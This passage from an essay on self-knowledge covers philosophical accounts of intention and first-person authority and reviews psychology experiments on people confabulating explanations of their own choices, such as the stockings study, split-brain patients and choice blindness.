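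The American philosopher Michael Bratman starts with these cases. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that an intention is a state of its own kind, and not a combination of desires and beliefs. Ruth may want to go to the party and also want to spend the evening at home, and there is nothing irrational about wanting both. Once she *intends* to go, three things change:

- The intention settles the matter. She stops weighing the party against an evening at home.
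- It is stable. She does not reopen the question every few hours, but only if something important changes, such as a friend falling ill.
- It has to fit with her other plans and with what she believes. She can't sensibly also intend to be at a concert across town, and she has to work out how to get to the party.

Bratman says people have such states because they have little time to think and often have to act together. If Ruth decided everything at the last moment, she could not book a train, and Tom could not count on seeing her.

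On Bratman's view, an intention exists before the action and helps control it, which Anscombe denied. It need not be a conscious episode, since Ruth still intends to go to the party while asleep on Tuesday night. Bratman identifies an intention by what it does, much as Lewis identified being pleased.

Bratman's account also separates what people intend from what they merely expect. In his example, one bomber pilot wants to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the bombs will kill children in the school next door, while another wants to kill the children to terrorise the enemy. We can apply his reasoning to the two men at the pump, who both know that the water is poisoned. Suppose the household switches to bottled water. The man who intends to poison them will look for another way, and he will refuse any job that would interfere, such as fitting a filter. The man who is only earning his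 wages will keep pumping, and he will fit the filter if someone pays him. Anscombe draws the same distinction between the men by asking them "Why?", but she needs them to answer honestly, whereas the differences Bratman describes show up in what they go on to do.

The planning theory explains less when people act without planning. If someone throws Ruth a ball, she may catch it intentionally without having time to decide to catch it or to fit the catch in with her other plans. Anscombe's question still applies. Posing for the camera may be similar. Ruth sees the camera and smiles, and Tom can learn most of what there is to know about her intention from the order of her answers: she was smiling, to look happy in the picture, to please her grandmother.

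Bratman himself denied that people must intend everything they do intentionally. He imagines a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each, knowing that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both. He hits one of them, and surely does so intentionally. But if he had intended to hit that target, he must have intended to hit the other as well, since he was trying equally hard for both, and he could not rationally have intended both when he knew that this was impossible. So Bratman's theory explains what it is to have an intention, but we need something else to determine which actions are intentional.

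It does not tell us much about Ruth's smile if she was simply pleased to see Tom, because she had not planned to smile and was not smiling to achieve anything. Bäckström's "Why?" suits this case better, and Wittgenstein's remarks help with the earlier question of whether the movement of her mouth was a smile at all.

The man who hoovers early is a harder case. Anscombe would more or less take his word for why he does it, but Bratman's theory suggests some tests. If he is carrying out a plan to annoy his neighbour, he should lose interest in hoovering early when the neighbour is away, and look for another way to annoy him if the neighbour buys earplugs. If he is merely glad of the annoyance, he should keep hoovering early in both cases. The neighbour could observe what he does. The man himself may never have asked what he would do if the neighbour bought earplugs, and he might get the answer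 wrong.

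## How agents might know their own reasons

If we ask the man who hoovers early why he does it then, he will answer at once, apparently without consulting any evidence. Ruth will do the same when Tom asks why she smiled. Philosophers have given at least five accounts of what people are doing when they answer such questions, and the answer is a different kind of evidence on each account.

| Account | What Ruth does when she says "I was pleased to see you" | What her answer is |
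| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner sense | Reports a state that a process in her brain has detected | A reading, as from a gauge |
| Self-interpretation | Works out her state from her conduct, her silent thoughts and the circumstances | An inference |
| Transparency | Considers Tom's arrival and finds it welcome | A judgement about his arrival |
| Avowal | Expresses her pleasure in words | A symptom, like the smile |
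| Commitment | Takes a stand that she will have to live up to | An undertaking |

More than one of these accounts may be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) points out that the main accounts often try to explain knowledge of different things, such as sensations in one case and intentions in another, so people may use several methods.

An agent has *privileged access* to her own states if she can learn about them more reliably than an observer could with the same information and effort. She has *first-person authority* if others should normally take her word about them. She can have authority without privileged access. For example, we take a woman's word about what is in her kitchen cupboards, but only because she has spent more time in her kitchen than we have.

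### A monitor in the brain

Armstrong took mental states to be inner states that are apt to produce behaviour, and he thought that people can detect these states in themselves. In *Introspection*, a chapter of his 1968 book, he describes this "inner sense" as the brain scanning itself. Ruth's pleasure is a state of her brain that causes another, her belief that she is pleased, much as a tree in front of her causes her to believe that there is a tree. She doesn't need an inner eye for this, just as people don't need to point a sense organ at their limbs to feel how they are placed.

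Ryle had objected to an older view that every mental process comes with an awareness of it. That awareness would also be a mental process, requiring a further awareness, and so on without end. Armstrong avoids this problem by allowing the last scanner in the series to go unscanned, though another could in principle have scanned it.

On his account, introspection can go wrong, as eyesight can. A man's fear may cause him to believe, wrongly, that he is angry. We also learn rather little from introspection. When something presses on our skin, we may feel how hard it is pressing but not what it is. Similarly, Ruth could detect a state apt to make her smile without knowing that it is a state of her brain.

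Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, describe a mechanism of this kind in more detail. They suppose the mind keeps its beliefs in a "Belief Box" and its desires in a "Desire Box". The boxes stand for the different jobs that beliefs and desires do, not for places in the brain. A Monitoring Mechanism copies an item from the Belief Box, such as *Tom has come*, inserts it into the frame "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in the box. It does much the same for desires and intentions. This assumes that there are separate items to copy, an assumption Stich had questioned with Ramsey and Garon in 1990.

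The best evidence for such a mechanism comes from people who sit still and report their thoughts. Nichols and Stich cite experiments in which people thought aloud while multiplying 36 by 24, so that psychologists could compare the steps they reported with the steps the calculation requires. In another experiment, people had to decide whether two letters were in alphabetical order. They said afterwards that they had run through a stretch of the alphabet, and the time they had taken correlated with the number of letters they reported. It is hard to see how they could have worked this out from their own behaviour.

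The hardest case is explaining why one acted. Nichols and Stich distinguish *detecting* a mental state from *reasoning* about what it leads to, and their mechanism only detects. Through it, the man with the hoover could learn that he wants to annoy his neighbour and that he believes he will have no time later, but not which of these got him out of bed. To find that out, he has to use the same general knowledge of psychology that he would use to explain somebody else's behaviour. Nichols and Stich welcome this result because it lets them accept the mistakes that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found people making about the causes of their behaviour. But it means that their theory uses inner sense to explain only how people know their states, and has to treat knowledge of reasons as self-interpretation.

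Armstrong's scanner does not obviously do better. It can detect a state that is apt to produce a smile, but that state may not have produced this particular smile.

### Interpreting oneself

Ryle thought that we find out about ourselves in much the same way as we find out about other people, and that the differences lie in how much evidence we have. A teacher learns that a pupil is lazy by following his work, listening to his excuses and comparing him with others. A pupil judging whether he himself is lazy has more evidence than the teacher, because he knows what he says silently to himself and is present whenever he makes an excuse. But he will find it harder to compare himself fairly with other pupils, because he is both the examiner and the person being examined.

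Ryle also describes limits to self-knowledge. A man may know that he is whistling "Tipperary" but not that he is whistling it in order to seem calm. Or he may know that too, but not that he is hiding the effects of a guilty conscience. An observant friend might realise this before he does. Sandis warns against confusing the reason someone acted on with whatever explains why he took it as a reason. The man was whistling to seem calm. His guilt explains why he wanted to seem calm, but that doesn't make it his "real" reason for whistling.

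The philosopher Carruthers (2011) develops the idea into a theory of how the mind works in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*. On this theory, a single faculty interprets everyone's thoughts, including our own, using only sensory information. In our own case, this includes mental images and *inner speech*, the sentences we say silently to ourselves. When "Oh good, it's Tom" runs through Ruth's head, she interprets it as she would if a friend had said it aloud. This gives Carruthers a reply to the joke about the behaviourists and to the experiment with the letters. Someone who sits still and silently recites part of the alphabet has plenty to interpret, even though nobody else can hear it.

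His main evidence is that people make mistakes about what they themselves think. In a typical experiment, students who oppose an increase in tuition fees write an essay in favour of one. The experimenters make some of them feel they have little choice, and have the others sign a statement that they are writing freely. Afterwards, the students who think they chose freely report much weaker opposition to the increase, or even support for it. The other students do not, though their arguments are typically just as good. If the experimenters first ask how important the issue is, the students who chose freely say it is unimportant, and then report opposing the increase as much as before.

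Carruthers explains that these students feel bad because they have freely argued for something harmful. When they reach the questionnaire, they try out various answers in their heads and pick one that makes what they did seem less bad and so feels right. They then think they believe the answer they gave. He argues that if they had direct access to their real opinion, they would notice that they were lying, which should make them feel worse.

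Carruthers suggests why we might always be interpreting ourselves without feeling that we are. When we listen to other people, we know they may be lying or hiding something, so we sometimes stop and wonder what they mean. In our own case, he suggests, the faculty we use to interpret other people follows a shortcut: if you think you are in a certain state, then you are. So we accept the first interpretation without noticing that it is an interpretation.

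A philosopher who commented on Carruthers's essay objected that if Ruth infers that she believes something from having said it silently, she must have reason to think that she usually believes what she says silently. She could have checked this only if she had some other way of knowing her beliefs. Carruthers might answer that the habit of taking silent remarks as sincere is built in, or that she learnt from other people that sentences usually express beliefs. But she could have such a habit without it giving her knowledge. The commentator also noted that people can make mistakes about their own thoughts and still know them better than anyone else does. The essay experiments do not measure how the students compare with observers.

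The self-interpretation theory best explains cases in which someone discovers a motive. Suppose the man notices that he hasn't once hoovered early since his neighbour went on holiday. He concludes, to his surprise, that he had been doing it because of the neighbour, as anyone who had kept a record of his behaviour might. The theory less easily explains how a person can say at once what she is about to do, before there is any conduct to interpret and without having said anything to herself. Carruthers has to suppose that some image or feeling gave her enough evidence.

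If this theory is right, Tom should treat Ruth's explanation like the opinion of a friend who knows her very well and is inclined to take her side.

### Considering the matter itself

The philosopher Gareth Evans noticed that people can often answer a question about their own minds without thinking about their minds. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies, alliances and governments, just as you would if they had asked whether there *will* be one. Philosophers call this method *transparency*, because you look through the belief to what it is about.

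*Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes three attractions of the method. It is reliable, since someone who has just concluded that there will be a war very probably believes it. It works only in the first person, because you can learn little or nothing about what someone else believes from your own assessment of the political situation. It also requires no special faculty for looking inward.

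But the method is also puzzling, because facts about armies are not evidence about anyone's beliefs. The philosopher Alex Byrne accepts that a person who uses it is making a strange inference, from "there will be a war" to "I believe there will be a war". She can start from "there will be a war" only if she already believes it, so her conclusion is true, even though this looks like a terrible way to reason because she has no belief about most truths. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), says instead that she is *making up* her mind when she considers the question, so her answer is more like a decision than a discovery.

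*Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief* (Gertler, 2011) objects to this method because someone who considers a question may form a new belief instead of finding out what she already believed. This also suggests a different explanation of the essay experiments. Transparency is a plausible way for a question about someone's beliefs to lead her to form a new one, though Carruthers says there is none. A student asked whether she opposes the increase thinks about the increase, with her own arguments for it fresh in her mind and a strong motive for finding them good. She may change her mind then and report her new opinion correctly. I find this at least as plausible as the idea that she misreads an old opinion, though it doesn't make her report a more reliable guide to what she thought an hour ago.

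Keeling (2019), in *The transparency method and knowing our reasons*, argues that people can also use the transparency method to learn their reasons, at least for beliefs. To learn why she believes something, a person asks herself what good reasons there are for believing it. For example, someone who wants to know why she thinks the shop is shut might consider the shop and answer that the lights are off.

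This works well if only one good reason comes to mind and she still accepts it. It works much less well for the man with the hoover. If he asks himself what good reasons there are for hoovering early, he may answer that he will have no time later and that his neighbour deserves the noise. Or he may be too decent to count the second as a good reason. Either way, he learns what he thinks of the two reasons, but not which one he acted on.

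Anyone who sincerely answers "Will there be a war?" thereby believes the answer, but judging whether there was a good reason for a past action doesn't determine why it happened. When Ruth asks herself whether Tom's arrival was a good reason to smile, her answer settles only what she thinks now, because whatever caused the smile did so before she answered. She might remember considering the question at the time, but people seldom stop to consider whether to smile at a friend.

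AK, the girl with electrodes in her brain, seems to have confabulated when she picked something funny to explain her laughter. In *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, Keeling suggests why people do this. We think we ought to be able to explain our attitudes by giving our reasons, and when we can't, we still want to meet that obligation. Keeling argues that confabulation is therefore grounds for thinking that people do have distinctive access to their reasons, contrary to what most people assume. This may be right, since we would hardly expect such answers from one another if nobody could ever give them. But people can also feel obliged to know things they have no good way of knowing.

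If Ruth uses transparency, Tom learns what she thinks of his arrival. That is good evidence that she is pleased now, but only indirect evidence about why she smiled.

### Expressing instead of reporting

Wittgenstein questioned whether people who say "I'm in pain" are normally reporting anything. When a child falls over and cries, adults teach him to say "Ow!" and later "It hurts" instead of crying. Wittgenstein thought that the words replace the crying and do not describe it. If so, asking how the child found out that he was in pain before he said "It hurts" is as mistaken as asking how he found out before he cried. Philosophers call a remark like "It hurts" an *avowal*.

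The same sentence can be an avowal on one occasion and a report on another. *Words as Deeds* (2000) explains that, for Wittgenstein, the difference lies in what led up to the words. If someone who has drunk burgundy for years says "I prefer burgundy" without stopping to think, she is expressing a preference. Her words are an avowal, even though they are not an outburst like a cry of pain. If she had never considered the question and worked out her answer from what she usually buys, she would be reporting her preference.

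Ryle gives the example of a man struggling with a knotted shoelace. He tugs at it and talks to it fretfully, and both are things an annoyed man is ready to do. We can tell from his words that he is annoyed, even though he is talking about the shoelace. Similarly, when a lorry driver urgently asks for the road to London, we learn that he is anxious to find it, though he isn't trying to tell us that.

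An obvious objection is that, unlike a smile, Ruth's statement "I'm pleased to see you" can be true or false. Tom can deny it, or infer from it that she won't mind if he stays. The philosopher Dorit Bar-On answers by distinguishing what Ruth does from what her sentence means. Ruth expresses her pleasure by speaking, as she does by smiling. But her sentence also means that she is pleased, so it is true under the same conditions as "Ruth is pleased" when her sister says it.

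The table lists avowals as symptoms, but Wittgenstein would have objected to the word. Schroeder (2018) explains in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy* that Wittgenstein used "symptom" for something we have found by experience to accompany something else, such as a rash that accompanies a certain illness. Crying and groaning are instead *criteria* of pain, because counting them as evidence of pain is part of understanding the word "pain". They can still mislead us, because people pretend. But if avowals are like groans in this way, Tom can rely on Ruth's statement about her pleasure without first checking whether her past ones were accurate. He only needs to ask whether she is sincere.

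Pain supports this account best, because it makes little sense to suppose that someone who sincerely says she is in pain is mistaken. Pleasure and irritation don't support it quite as well. Ryle observes that people who are plainly flustered will sincerely deny that they are irritated.

The hardest case is an explanation of something in the past. If Ruth cries "I'm so pleased to see you!" as Tom comes through the door, her words and her smile express the same pleasure. But if he asks her later why she smiled, "I was pleased" can hardly express a feeling she no longer has. If she is still beaming at him, that is some evidence that she was pleased a few minutes earlier, but it doesn't explain why she smiled. AK's remark about the surgeons likewise expressed her amusement without showing what had caused it.

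### Taking a stand

All these accounts ask how well a self-explanation fits something that is already there. But a person who explains herself also gives other people something to hold her to. Moran and the philosopher Victoria McGeer both emphasise this. As Gertler (2018), in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, describes the dispute, philosophers on Moran's side complain that their opponents treat us as mere observers of our own minds, when believing and intending are things we *do*, for reasons. When we avow an attitude, we commit ourselves to it. (Gertler defends the opponents.)

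An example in the encyclopedia shows that someone who only observes herself can report an attitude without committing to it. Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. He is wrong, but she trusts him and believes it. When Kate then says "I distrust my mother", she is passing on his diagnosis. She has not looked at her mother's conduct and decided that it calls for distrust, and she may well go on telling her mother everything. If she had said it as a commitment, she would have had to start keeping a few secrets or take it back.

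McGeer adds that people can make their self-descriptions true by living up to them. The man with the hoover says that he hoovers early because he will have no time later. Having said so, he would be embarrassed to be caught hoovering at seven on a Saturday when he had the whole day free, so he begins to lie in on Saturdays. After a few months, his explanation has become true, partly because he gave it.

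This is the best case for the commitment account, because his explanation covers what he will go on doing. The account is harder to apply to a single past act. On an internal-state account, whatever got him out of bed on the first morning did so before he gave his explanation, and nothing he does on later Saturdays can change that. But on a behaviour-based account, if nothing he had done or would have done favoured one reason over the other, his later conduct extends the pattern, and we might read the first morning as the start of it. We might equally say that he has changed. For example, someone who gives money to charity by mistake, enjoys the praise and becomes a regular donor does not make the first gift generous by continuing to give.

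A person can commit herself to an explanation that was false when she gave it, and then arrange her life to fit it. Her later conduct will match it, so her friends may wrongly conclude that she had known herself all along.

If Ruth's "I was pleased to see you" is a commitment, it is good evidence of how she will treat Tom for the rest of the evening, provided she usually keeps her word, but poor evidence of what caused her facial expression.

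### Authority on a behaviour-based account

Someone who doesn't believe in inner states can still explain why we should take Ruth's word about herself. Ryle's account can do this, although he denied privileged access, and even if Ruth's pleasure is a pattern in what she does and would do, which Tom can observe too, with a better view of her face. Believing in inner states doesn't guarantee any special knowledge of them, as Carruthers, who also denies privileged access, shows.

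She has more evidence than Tom, as the teacher who was his own pupil had. But Ryle also thought that knowing what we are doing is mostly not a matter of evidence. A gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the shed and keeps his coat handy. He doesn't have to keep telling himself that it will rain. His expectation consists in his being ready for it, and one of the things he is ready to do is to say "It's going to rain" if someone asks. Likewise, a man who is whistling a tune is ready for the next note, and also ready to tell anyone who asks what he is whistling. He needn't watch himself to do either. (Anscombe would have agreed that he needn't, though she explained it differently.)

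An onlooker has to find out what the whistler is ready to do. In a passage that Stout discusses in *What you know when you know how someone behaves*, Ryle writes that "the spectator is finding what the author is inventing". Stout suggests that we attribute a belief to someone when her way of behaving takes something for granted. If a woman who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella whenever she goes out, her way of behaving takes it for granted that it will rain, so we can say she believes it will. This fits well with transparency, because the woman herself doesn't have to study her umbrella habits to know what she believes. She already treats rain as a fact, so she is ready to say "It's going to rain", and if someone asks what she believes, she needs only to add "I think".

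A behaviour-based account can therefore treat what Ruth says about herself as part of the pattern, not just a comment on it. If she is posing, holding her smile until the shutter clicks and saying "I'm posing" both come from the same readiness. Her words are usually right for the same reason that her next movement usually fits her last one. She can be wrong, and if she often were, Tom could reasonably stop trusting what she says about herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers go further and say people's authority about their own minds is mainly a matter of social convention, so that anyone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "No, you don't" has normally misunderstood how we talk. But such a convention would be hard to sustain if what people said about themselves were a poor guide to what they did next.

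On Ryle's account, Ruth has more authority about some of her actions than others. He thought that a man who suddenly makes a witty remark is often surprised by it and doesn't know how he came to make it, because he wasn't prepared for it. A spontaneous smile can be just as sudden. If Ruth broke into a smile, she may have been no more prepared for it than Tom was, and like him, she may have to work out afterwards that he caused it. If she was posing, she had her face ready for the photographer and could have said so at the time. Tom also needs her help most in this case, since he could more easily have guessed that she was smiling because she was pleased.

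## Experiments on people's explanations of their own behaviour

To check whether Ruth is right about why she smiled, Tom would have to know what really caused the smile, and he doesn't. Psychologists get round this difficulty by supplying a cause themselves. They change one thing about a situation, see whether people behave differently as a result, and then ask them why they did what they did. If the change made a difference and people leave it out or deny it, they have missed something about their own behaviour. (Researchers now test language models in much the same way.)

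### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known experiment of this kind came about by accident. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe laying out clothes in shops, under the guise of a consumer survey, and trying without success to manipulate how the garments smelled. In one version, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. In another version, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and again favoured the right.

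The interviewers then asked people why they had chosen as they did. Shoppers cited qualities such as the knit or the weave, and nobody mentioned the stockings' position on the table. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers habitually put off choosing until they have seen everything, which favours the last item they see.

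In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then took a word-association test. Those who had learnt the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely than others to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues of this kind doubled the share of students who gave the expected word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

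These answers are reasonable. If 10% would have named Tide anyway, about half of the students who named it did not need the cue, and "my mother uses Tide" may fully explain their choice. The other half did need it, but it may only have reminded them of a brand they knew from home. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the factors they varied may often have been necessary without being sufficient, so people may have been right that something else mattered more. The students' main mistake was to leave out the cue, whereas the shoppers denied an influence even when someone pointed it out.

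People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In a third experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how strongly the passage affected readers, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

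Nisbett and Wilson warn that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that this hardly helped, because most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many others mattered, contrary to their predictions. They predicted the effects about as badly as the participants reported them.

### Guesses by people who weren't there

Mistakes alone do not show how people arrive at their explanations, so Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with observers who had only a description of the situation. They report no such comparison for the stockings experiment. In the word-pair experiment, the observers' guesses about which cues would work resembled what the participants said about themselves, and both had little to do with which cues actually worked.

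Their fullest comparison came from an experiment Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five things: whether the applicant was described as attractive, whether she had superb academic results, whether she had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each of the five things had influenced each judgement. Observers who never saw the file said how such things would influence their own judgements.

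In this table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

| Judgement | Readers' reports compared with the true effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were almost perfectly right about what had influenced their judgement of the applicant's intelligence. But the observers did just as well (0.98), since everyone knows that good results make a person seem intelligent. Neither group had much idea what influenced the other three judgements.

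Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their own judgements mostly rely on shared theories about what would be a plausible cause. If a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the guests were not people he strongly dislikes.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each one compares group averages across only five factors, so a single odd factor could change it considerably. Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilt coffee makes some readers like the applicant more and others less, and each reader correctly reports her own reaction. Observers might guess that the coffee makes no difference on average, and so match the readers' average report exactly, without knowing how any particular reader reacted. Critics who reanalysed the data soon afterwards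 concluded that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

### What people can still know

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions are less sweeping than their reputation suggests. They say that people *often* cannot report accurately how particular factors affected their judgements and choices. When people try, they *may* be relying on general theories rather than a memory of what went on in their minds. The boldest conclusion is that even correct explanations are correct only because the theory happens to fit the case.

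Nisbett and Wilson expect people to explain their behaviour correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and there is no other plausible cause to mistake for it. For example, a man who is hit by a stranger will know why he dislikes the stranger. They also accept that their experiments do not show that people could never observe how they reach a judgement, perhaps with coaching and an interruption at the right moment. They claim only that whatever access people have to this process is not enough to make their answers accurate a few seconds or minutes later.

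Nisbett and Wilson also exempt much self-knowledge from their criticism. They accept that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they are having, know more than observers do about their own emotions, opinions and plans, and may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. They call all this the *content* of the mind, as opposed to the processes that produce it. "I was posing for the photograph" is largely outside their criticism because it reports an intention. "I was pleased to see you" reports an emotion, and only Ruth's further claim that this was why she smiled is open to doubt. They would expect her to be right, because a friend's arrival is a very plausible cause of a smile, but they would say that Tom could have given the same explanation.

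People sometimes misremember their own past opinions. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which a persuasive fellow pupil changed a group of high-school students' minds about using buses to integrate schools. The students then remembered having held their new opinions all along, although the experimenters had reminded them that their original answers were on file.

### The chicken claw and the shovel

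The shoppers could see where the stockings were, but in some other experiments the person who has to explain an action has no access to what caused it.

To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the main bundle of nerves connecting the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left half can speak. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe a teenage patient known as P.S. They briefly showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to matching pictures on cards. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel.

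He had chosen the shovel to go with the snow, but the speaking half of his brain had not seen any snow. When the researchers asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he replied without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Another time, they showed the word "laugh" to the right half of his brain. He laughed, and explained that the researchers had a funny way of making a living, coming to test him every month.

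Like AK, who told her surgeons that they were funny, P.S. was *confabulating*, which means that his explanation was sincere but not grounded in what produced the behaviour. Neurologists first used the word for patients with damaged memories who filled the gaps with false stories without intending to deceive anyone. A confabulated explanation can also be true. The man at the party may well have enjoyed it because of the people, even if he said so only because that is why people generally enjoy parties.

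P.S.'s case shows that someone can explain his own action fluently by watching what his hand does and thinking of a reason for it, without noticing that this is all he is doing. Ryle and Carruthers think people often explain themselves this way. But researchers have tested only a small number of patients like him, and a surgeon had cut the connection that might have carried information about the snow to the speaking half of his brain, whereas Ruth's connection is intact. His case shows what the speaking half does when it lacks the information, but not how often other people lack it.

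### Swapped photographs

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observe that Nisbett and Wilson's paper was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that nobody was continuing its experiments. The year before, Hall and Johansson's team had devised a new method that relied on a conjuring trick.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. On some rounds the experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. On three of these rounds he had hidden a second photograph behind each visible one, so that he could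 slide the rejected face across instead while his sleeve covered the other card.

Participants noticed at the time in only 46 of 354 such rounds, or 13%. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed brought the figure to at most 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those given two or five seconds, but they still missed most of them. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards showed participants had not simply been afraid to speak up.

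Most people explained the choice they hadn't made as readily as they explained their real choices. Independent raters found no difference between the two sets of explanations in emotion, detail or confidence. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so they cannot have been reporting why they chose. But others cited a feature that only their original choice had, as when one participant claimed to have chosen a solemn woman because she smiled.

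Two explanations can sound the same without having the same source. Witnesses who identify the wrong man can be as confident and detailed as those who identify the right one, but that doesn't mean the witnesses who were right never saw him. So these results don't justify the "radical" reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is normal and we need a special reason to believe that any explanation is truthful.

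The effect has also appeared in other experiments, including some that did not use faces. When the team repeated the experiment with 80 people in 2006, the participants noticed 27.5% of the swaps. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom also used abstract patterns, and found that people seldom noticed a swap and often later remembered the swapped picture as their own choice. The most worrying version tested moral opinions, which people presumably care about more than a stranger's face. Keeling describes an experiment in which participants marked how far they agreed with ethical statements, and the experimenters secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own. Two participants who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent then explained why nobody should ever harm the innocent.

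People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they reached it through the wrong action. People seem to judge whether they got what they chose partly by the movement they made, not only by the outcome.

### Asking how instead of why

The participants had looked at each pair of faces just before they explained their choice, so they might have remembered it better than their answers suggested. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, tested this by repeating the experiment with 30 students. They planned three swaps for each student, but stopped the experiment as soon as the student openly spotted one. For two of the planned swaps, the interviewer asked the usual question, why the student had chosen that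 face. For the other, the interviewer left the photograph face down and first spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall the choice.

In these longer interviews, he encouraged the students to think back to the moment when they saw the two faces, and asked questions such as "What do you look at first?" and "And then?" He never asked "Why?", and whenever they began to justify the choice, he brought them back to what had happened.

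With this help, the students noticed 20 of 25 swaps (80%), even though they had to remember the faces for much longer than with the usual question. With that question, they noticed 16 of 48 (33%), about the same rate as people with unlimited time in the original experiment.

The 80% figure is slightly misleading, however, because it includes students who said they had noticed something only after the interviewer explained the trick. Students noticed at once in 8 of the 25 guided cases and 5 of the other 48, which is still a large difference. A more serious weakness is that the interviewer knew which photographs were false. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that he had not suggested anything about the faces, but transcripts don't record facial expressions, which could also have given students a hint.

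Remembering which face you chose also doesn't mean that you know why you chose it. The students gave detailed descriptions of how they had decided. Some said they had compared noses and eyes as if playing "spot the difference", and others said they had imagined saying hello to the women. A few of these details fit the evidence. Students who described a choice as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for the others. But the researchers had no independent way to check most of what the students said. They suggest recording eye movements, which would show whether someone who says she looked at the left-hand face first really did.

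The experiment shows that people can remember more than they report when asked the usual question. Someone asked why she chose the photograph she is holding can easily answer by looking at it. Similarly, Tom might learn more by asking Ruth what she noticed as he came in than by asking why she smiled.

### Choosing a flat

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, give better evidence that people know what influenced their choices. In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as rental homes, and then said how they believed they had chosen. The researchers used the choices to work out how each person had actually chosen, and compared this with what the person had said.

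A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose a woman is comparing flats, and that her choices fit this formula:

score = *a* × cheapness + *b* × brightness + *c* × closeness to work

She usually picks the flat with the higher score. The letters *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights she gives to each consideration. A computer can estimate all three from enough of her choices, though not from a single one. For example, if she keeps turning down cheaper flats for slightly brighter ones, *b* must be large compared with *a*. If she then says that rent mattered most to her, she is wrong. Some people use other strategies, such as looking only at the rent, and the researchers designed their method to allow for this.

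According to Morris and colleagues, people were more accurate about their own choices than well-informed observers were, and often knew how they had made them. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed counting a report as a sign of awareness only if it was more accurate than an observer's. They wanted this test because, although studies had found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say roughly how much weight they gave to different information, they suspected that these experts were only reciting what they had learnt in their training. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, people who choose between homes or films often have some awareness of how they are choosing.

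The result does not contradict the stockings experiment. Rent is a more obvious reason for rejecting a flat than position on a table is for choosing a pair of stockings. The method also measures someone's habits over many choices, not what decided one of them. A woman who keeps saying to herself "too dark" has evidence that an observer lacks, so Carruthers could say that she is interpreting herself with better information. Even if he is right, her friends have good reason to trust her account of what she wants in a flat over their own guesses.

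### Was the finer knit a reason?

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, objects that many psychologists overlook the difference between a person's reason for acting and what explains that reason. His example is Professor Moody, who thinks he marks essays purely on merit but is easily swayed by his mood. Moody gives an essay a low mark because it seems to him to lack structure. His mood explains why the essay struck him that way, but nobody marks an essay down *for the reason that* he is in a bad mood. So if Moody says that he marked it down for its lack of structure, he has given his reason correctly.

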